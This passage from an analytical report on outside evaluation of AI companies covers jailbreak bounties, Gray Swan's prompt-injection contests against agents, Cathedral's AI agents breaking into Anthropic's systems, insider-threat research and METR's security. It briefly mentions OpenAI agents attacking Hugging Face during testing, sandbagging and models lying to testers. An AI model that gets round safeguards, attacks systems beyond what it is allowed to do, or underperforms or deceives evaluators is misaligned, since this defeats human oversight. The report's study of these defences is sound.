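Financial auditors, by contrast, seem to do better work after their first few years with a client, probably because they learn more about the client every year, while bounty hunters keep seeing the same product from the outside. A company loses months of context when it replaces an embedded evaluator, but loses little when it replaces bounty hunters.

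### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI companies have offered their largest safety bounties for universal jailbreaks, ways to get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. In 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for them in dangerous fields such as biology and chemistry. The researchers mainly targeted constitutional classifiers, which are filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

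Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that about 183 participated actively and that they spent a total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Despite rewards of up to $15,000, none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions.

The estimate of hours comes from a survey with fewer than 60 responses, since Anthropic paid $50 for each and spent almost $3,000 in total. Still, the estimate makes the result much more useful, because a failure to find anything is hard to interpret without knowing how long people searched. If every hour of work were equally likely to succeed, 4,720 hours without a success would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one success every 1,600 hours, which is roughly a week of full-time work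 for forty people.

The filters in this first test also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a public challenge in February 2025. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Both the participants and the filters had changed since the first test, so it is impossible to tell whether the open invitation or the less restrictive filters led to these successes.

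Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another round that May to test safeguards the company was preparing for more dangerous models. Anthropic brought back earlier participants and invited new ones, as Maillart and colleagues would recommend. It kept the round invite-only so that it could respond to submissions quickly.

A later generation of the filters did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which participants had eight target questions. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A language model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it scored at least half as high as one from a model with no safeguards. A method that reliably reached 40% of that score would have counted as a failure on every question, although a partial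 answer to a dangerous question might still help someone.

When counting attempts, Anthropic also left out participants whose questions the filters refused 5% of the time or less. These people might have joined for reasons other than finding flaws, such as free use of the model.

OpenAI has run similar bounties on its biology safeguards. For its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that worked on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks. It offered the same top prize for GPT-5 and, in 2026, for GPT-5.5. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings, so the public would learn of a flaw only if OpenAI chose to publish it. Paying only the first finder gives others little reason to keep looking once someone has won.

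### Contests run with government institutes

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, runs much larger contests in which participants attack AI agents and win if an agent breaks one of its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of an agent disclosing another patient's medical records. The contest it describes had a prize fund of about $170,000, and Britain's AI Security Institute was among the sponsors.

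Gray Swan followed it with a recurring contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan built the contest with the British institute, its American counterpart and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contest ran once in late 2025 and five more times by the end of August 2026. Participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money.

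| Contest | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 2025 contest, 22 agents | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 60,000 |
| An early round on indirect prompt injection, 13 models | 464 people, about 272,000 attempts | 8,648 |

About one attempt in 30 succeeded in each contest. In the second, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. These rates are a fairly good way to rank the models, because the same crowd attacked all of them, but a poor measure of how safe any of them is, since a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 140 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

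In late 2026, Gray Swan was also running a three-week bounty on indirect prompt injection against agents in the software that customers use. Reflection, one of the developers paying for it, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Developers who sponsor a contest on their own models have an interest in the result, but they control it less than they would a private report, because rivals and government institutes also take part.

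### Expert teams with inside information

A few specialists who know how a safeguard works may find more vulnerabilities than a large crowd without that knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute access to unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards, to versions of its models without the usual refusals, and to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

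By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, which is still far less than the thousands of hours spent in Anthropic's bounties.

Inside information is probably worth less than the gap suggests. The institute employs full-time specialists, tested different systems, and may have used a definition of success that was easier to meet. In the auditing experiments, better use of the same access raised success rates considerably, so skill could account for much of the gap. A company could measure the effect of inside information by giving a random half of its invited bounty hunters a description of the safeguard and comparing the two halves' results.

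### What bounties leave out

A bounty covers only the flaws the company has agreed to pay for. Anthropic's security bounty excludes break-ins that involve an insider, physical intrusion, and attempts to trick employees. It also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what its models say, which people can report by email instead. Some of these limits are sensible, because no company wants strangers sending its staff fraudulent messages in the hope of a reward. But a real thief could use any of the excluded methods, so a year with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the company is protected against them.

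Bounty hunters and contest entrants mostly cannot find flaws that arise in training or internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no bounty hunter could have seen them. The METR employee who found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring was working inside the company.

Bounties also reward single, reproducible flaws. If a participant notices a dozen small oddities and suspects that together they mean the model is hiding something, they have nothing to submit. And a company cannot set a bounty for the judgement that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is the main conclusion of a risk report.

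### Legal protection and the Cathedral dispute

In the United States, entering someone else's computer system without permission can be a federal crime, so a bounty hunter depends on the company's consent. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department can change that policy, and companies can still sue. Companies therefore often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the bounty's rules.

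Anthropic's policy contains such a promise, but Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether somebody has acted in good faith. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They must not deliberately read stored messages or other data, and they must report any data they do see and keep none of it.

In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral tested the limits of these rules. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier, and that investors already valued it at $1.4 billion. Cathedral ran AI agents under Anthropic's bounty and said they found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought from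 other companies, and reached meeting records, salary details and Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Both accounts of the timing could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt.

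The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules or truthfully disclosed everything it did, and had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

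The May version of the rules would not easily have settled this. Someone who gets into a messaging system has to see something to prove it, and the policy does not specify how many messages are too many. Anthropic would have had to judge the conduct of a company that had just embarrassed it, the same conflict of interest that makes people distrust internal evaluators. An outside arbiter could judge instead, and a few examples of sufficient proof would help researchers know when to stop.

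Cathedral had a commercial interest in publicity because it sells AI security tools, and a well-known victim helps it advertise them. The May policy set a discretionary reward of $100 for flaws that Anthropic passes on to another company and that company then fixes. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in a supplier's software may therefore gain far more from publicity than from the bounty, and has a reason to make the finding sound as alarming as possible.

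Anthropic's promise also binds only Anthropic. The supplier whose software Cathedral's agents exploited could still object, unless it had made a similar promise. People who test models without an invitation have even less protection. Anthropic asks them to report jailbreaks, but the bounty's safe harbour protects research that follows a policy, and that policy excludes jailbreaks. A short promise that covers good-faith tests of Anthropic's models and commits the company not to close testers' accounts would remove doubt about whether they are protected, with little burden on the company.

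## Insider-threat research and the risks of giving outsiders access

An embedded evaluator has a badge, a company account and colleagues who answer questions. A dishonest or careless one could therefore do much more damage than a dishonest bounty hunter, who can do little that any other stranger couldn't. AI companies often cite security when they limit what outsiders can see, and insider-threat research offers some evidence on how seriously to take that reason.

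CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines an insider threat as the possibility that someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation will harm it, deliberately or by accident. The definition covers contractors and visiting evaluators as well as employees.

### Who the insiders were

Much of the research consists of collected cases. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski et al., 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. Of the saboteurs, 59% were former employees or contractors and 86% had held technical jobs. Before the sabotage, about 80% had behaved in ways that worried people at work. In CERT's cases of stolen trade secrets, the thefts cluster in the weeks around a resignation.

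Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that insiders were involved in 35% of breaches, but 73% of those were errors, such as sending data to the wrong person. Other insider actions accounted for roughly one in ten of all breaches.

The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan studied security failures at nuclear plants, military bases and other guarded places in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They report that in every theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known, an insider did it or helped. In 1992, for example, an engineer at a Russian plant in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kg of enriched uranium. He knew how much material the plant could lose without raising an alarm, and he took amounts small enough to pass as normal losses.

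Colleagues often notice that something is wrong and do nothing effective about it. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two officers described him as a ticking time bomb. His supervisors still wrote him good evaluations, and the army promoted him.

Bunn and Sagan think organisations overrate their own people's loyalty, assuming that serious insider problems happen elsewhere. Managers have vetted their staff and usually like them. Years without a known theft look like proof of loyalty, although an undetected theft would leave the same record. A manager who acts on a suspicion may also lose a useful colleague and have to admit to a bad hire.

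These collections share the main weakness of accident inquiries. CERT relies heavily on court records and press reports, so it misses insiders whom nobody caught and cases that companies settled quietly. It also has no comparison group of disgruntled employees who did nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 of a company's 1,000 employees will steal from it and both of them show warning signs, as do 100 honest colleagues. Then 98% of the people with warning signs are honest. A safety researcher who keeps objecting to management's decisions could easily be one of those honest people.

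### What evaluators add to the risk

Every embedded evaluator is one more person the company has to trust and an attacker can target. Evaluators add less risk when many employees already know a secret. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year (also invented). If 1,000 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance of at least one leak that year from 63.2% to 63.5%. If only ten employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 1.0% to 1.6%.

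So security is a weak reason to keep evaluators from seeing documents that most researchers at the company can open, but a much better one when only ten people know the information. This assumes that evaluators are about as trustworthy as employees. There is little evidence either way, but the case collections include many people whom their employers had vetted.

The AI industry has had trouble with both insiders and outsiders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case of a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. It also cites LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

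An evaluator that works with several companies may be an especially attractive target, because a thief could get secrets about all of them in one place. It is also likely to have a much smaller security budget than any of the companies.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper's main product is a matrix that maps kinds of access against kinds of security risk. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier companies. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google supported the project.

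The matrix has eight rows for access, and its columns cover seven risks and one outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to do real harm. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it.

| Access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Getting round safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
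| Changing the model's internals | Tampering; getting round safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts the agreement |
| Settings, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding a similar model; accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and networks | Access that outlasts the agreement |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the agreement |

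The matrix is useful because it divides the general worry about deep access into specific risks. For instance, an evaluator who can read a model's activations but not alter the model poses no direct risk of tampering. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall. That ability includes fine-tuning, which was the most useful method in the British sandbagging game, so here there is a trade-off between security and detection.

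The ratings are expert judgements and do not estimate how likely any harm is. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluators. The matrix also doesn't subtract the risk that would exist without evaluator access. It rates ordinary prompting "high" for getting round safeguards, but every customer can send prompts, and companies hire evaluators partly to get round safeguards. It also has no row for talking to staff or reading their internal messages, which is the access that OpenAI restricted most tightly in its November pilots.

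For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, a company can let evaluators work with the weights only in a computing environment that nothing can leave, log their sessions, and require them to destroy data afterwards. Credentials that expire automatically keep access from outlasting the agreement, and CERT's findings about former employees suggest that this is one of the most valuable controls.

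Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list. A company that refuses access because it has no secure environment is therefore in the best position to fix that problem.

They also advise evaluators to request only the access they need for their evaluation. That works for a fixed set of tests but less well for an investigation, because investigators often don't know what they need until they have looked. METR's team needed three visits to OpenAI to get a fuller dataset and learn what one recurring name meant.

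### METR's precautions and two attacks

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it and can see its outputs. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as revealing a project in a meeting title, betting on a prediction market, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model.

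Under some of these rules, METR's staff may comment on companies only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about a company except in official communications. This protects secrets, but it also prevents an evaluator who thinks a company is careless from casually saying so. Siloing similarly limits criticism inside METR, because colleagues who cannot see a team's evidence cannot challenge how the team interpreted it.

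METR described these measures as they stood in February 2026. The following month, an attacker stole a key to its account for using public models. According to MSSP Alert's *AI safety organization METR reports API key theft and credit misuse*, the key was exposed by a researcher's personal system that anyone could reach over the internet. The system was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw let visitors in when the login check failed. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, attackers also probed METR's public systems. METR disclosed both incidents on 31 August and said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information.

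The incidents give companies a fair reason to worry about an evaluator's security, since a thief went unstopped for three weeks. But the stolen key gave access only to models that the public could already use. METR's practice of keeping access to unreleased models separate may have prevented a much worse loss.

### Protecting the tests from the company

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what each side requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when neither of these overlaps is empty:

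P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M)

An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the company wants to keep to itself. The company may want to see the test questions to check the result, but the evaluator wants to keep them out of training data. The questions may also be dangerous to share if they draw on classified knowledge about weapons.

Ordinary access through a company's servers protects the company but not the evaluator, because the company can record everything the evaluator sends. ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has a fully private set of questions, but its creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set instead.

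Bucknall and colleagues want cryptography or special hardware to protect both the company and the evaluator. In one arrangement, the company would load its encrypted model into a sealed part of a processor, and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. The hardware would run a program both had approved and release only the scores. This suits automated tests much better than the work of an embedded evaluator, who has to read transcripts and follow up on anything odd.

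Evaluators can also protect themselves more easily by holding back half their questions for the next model. If that model did much better on the questions the company had already seen than on equally hard new ones, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the company had trained it on the old ones.

The evaluator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one being sold, since a company could submit a cautious version and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which wouldn't reveal how the model works. The numbers would need some independent check, because a company willing to swap models could presumably swap their numbers too.

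### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Mikita Balesni had also worked on. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

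OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations by all three researchers, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

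The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ a good deal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along.
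- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He says that senior people knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

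By these accounts, the accusation about METR concerns only Korbak. All three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal reasons, and dismissed employees have an interest in describing their own conduct favourably. But the two sides' statements conflict on whether OpenAI had a clear written policy at the time on what Korbak could tell METR, and documents could settle that. OpenAI could publish any such policy without revealing anything about the three employees.

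METR kept working with OpenAI after the dismissals, which the three had feared might end the relationship, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November. The three had also feared that OpenAI would give outsiders much narrower access. The November pilots were narrower than Altman had promised, but nothing shows that the dismissals were the cause.

### When candour counts as a leak

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the company's data has a two-day gap. The engineer is doing good work if the company appointed them to answer factual questions, but breaching confidentiality if the company requires its lawyers to approve each answer. CERT's definition of an insider threat doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it depends on whether an act could harm the organisation, and an honest answer to an evaluator often could.

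OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024. He said the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months before. According to *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, he also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written an unrelated memo criticizing the company's security.

Whistleblower law does not fit this kind of case well. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a nonprofit evaluator. American trade-secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other breach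 of law. Korbak does not claim to have been reporting either. He says he was doing his job. Most American employers can dismiss staff without showing a good reason.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for a broader promise. They wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Even this promise would not clearly cover private conversations with an evaluator the company had invited.

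A contract between the company and the evaluator could list the subjects that named employees may discuss freely, and state that honest answers on those subjects are not grounds for discipline. The evaluator would promise to keep the answers confidential until the usual redaction process was complete. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. Such rules would also protect the company, because an employee who broke them could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

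### When security is a convenient excuse

Companies have good reasons to fear theft, but they also have other reasons to keep secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may keep its training data private to protect its users, but also to avoid copyright claims. As with Anthropic's redactions, an outsider who is refused access can't see the company's motive and has to judge the refusal by its terms.

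It is most useful to compare outside evaluators with the people a company lets in for its own purposes. If hundreds of employees and a data-labelling contractor can read a document, the company needs a specific reason to withhold it from a vetted evaluator. Contractors carry risks too. Hurel and colleagues cite a report that an Anthropic contractor left a folder of guidance for training the company's models open to the public.

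The case for a security restriction also depends on what a thief could do with the information. Model weights would be very valuable to a rival or a hostile state, so a ban on copying them protects much more than a ban on reporting that a model lied to its testers, unless the report would reveal how to make it lie. Security is usually a better reason to control where evaluators work and what they can take away than to stop them from reading a document on company premises.

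Limits that a company writes down before the work begins are more believable than limits that appear after an unflattering draft. If the evaluator can publish a list of refused requests, as Transluce can at OpenAI, readers can look for a pattern. For the hardest cases, the company and the evaluator could appoint a security specialist whom both trust to see the disputed material and decide whether the stated danger is real, which would give only one more person access.
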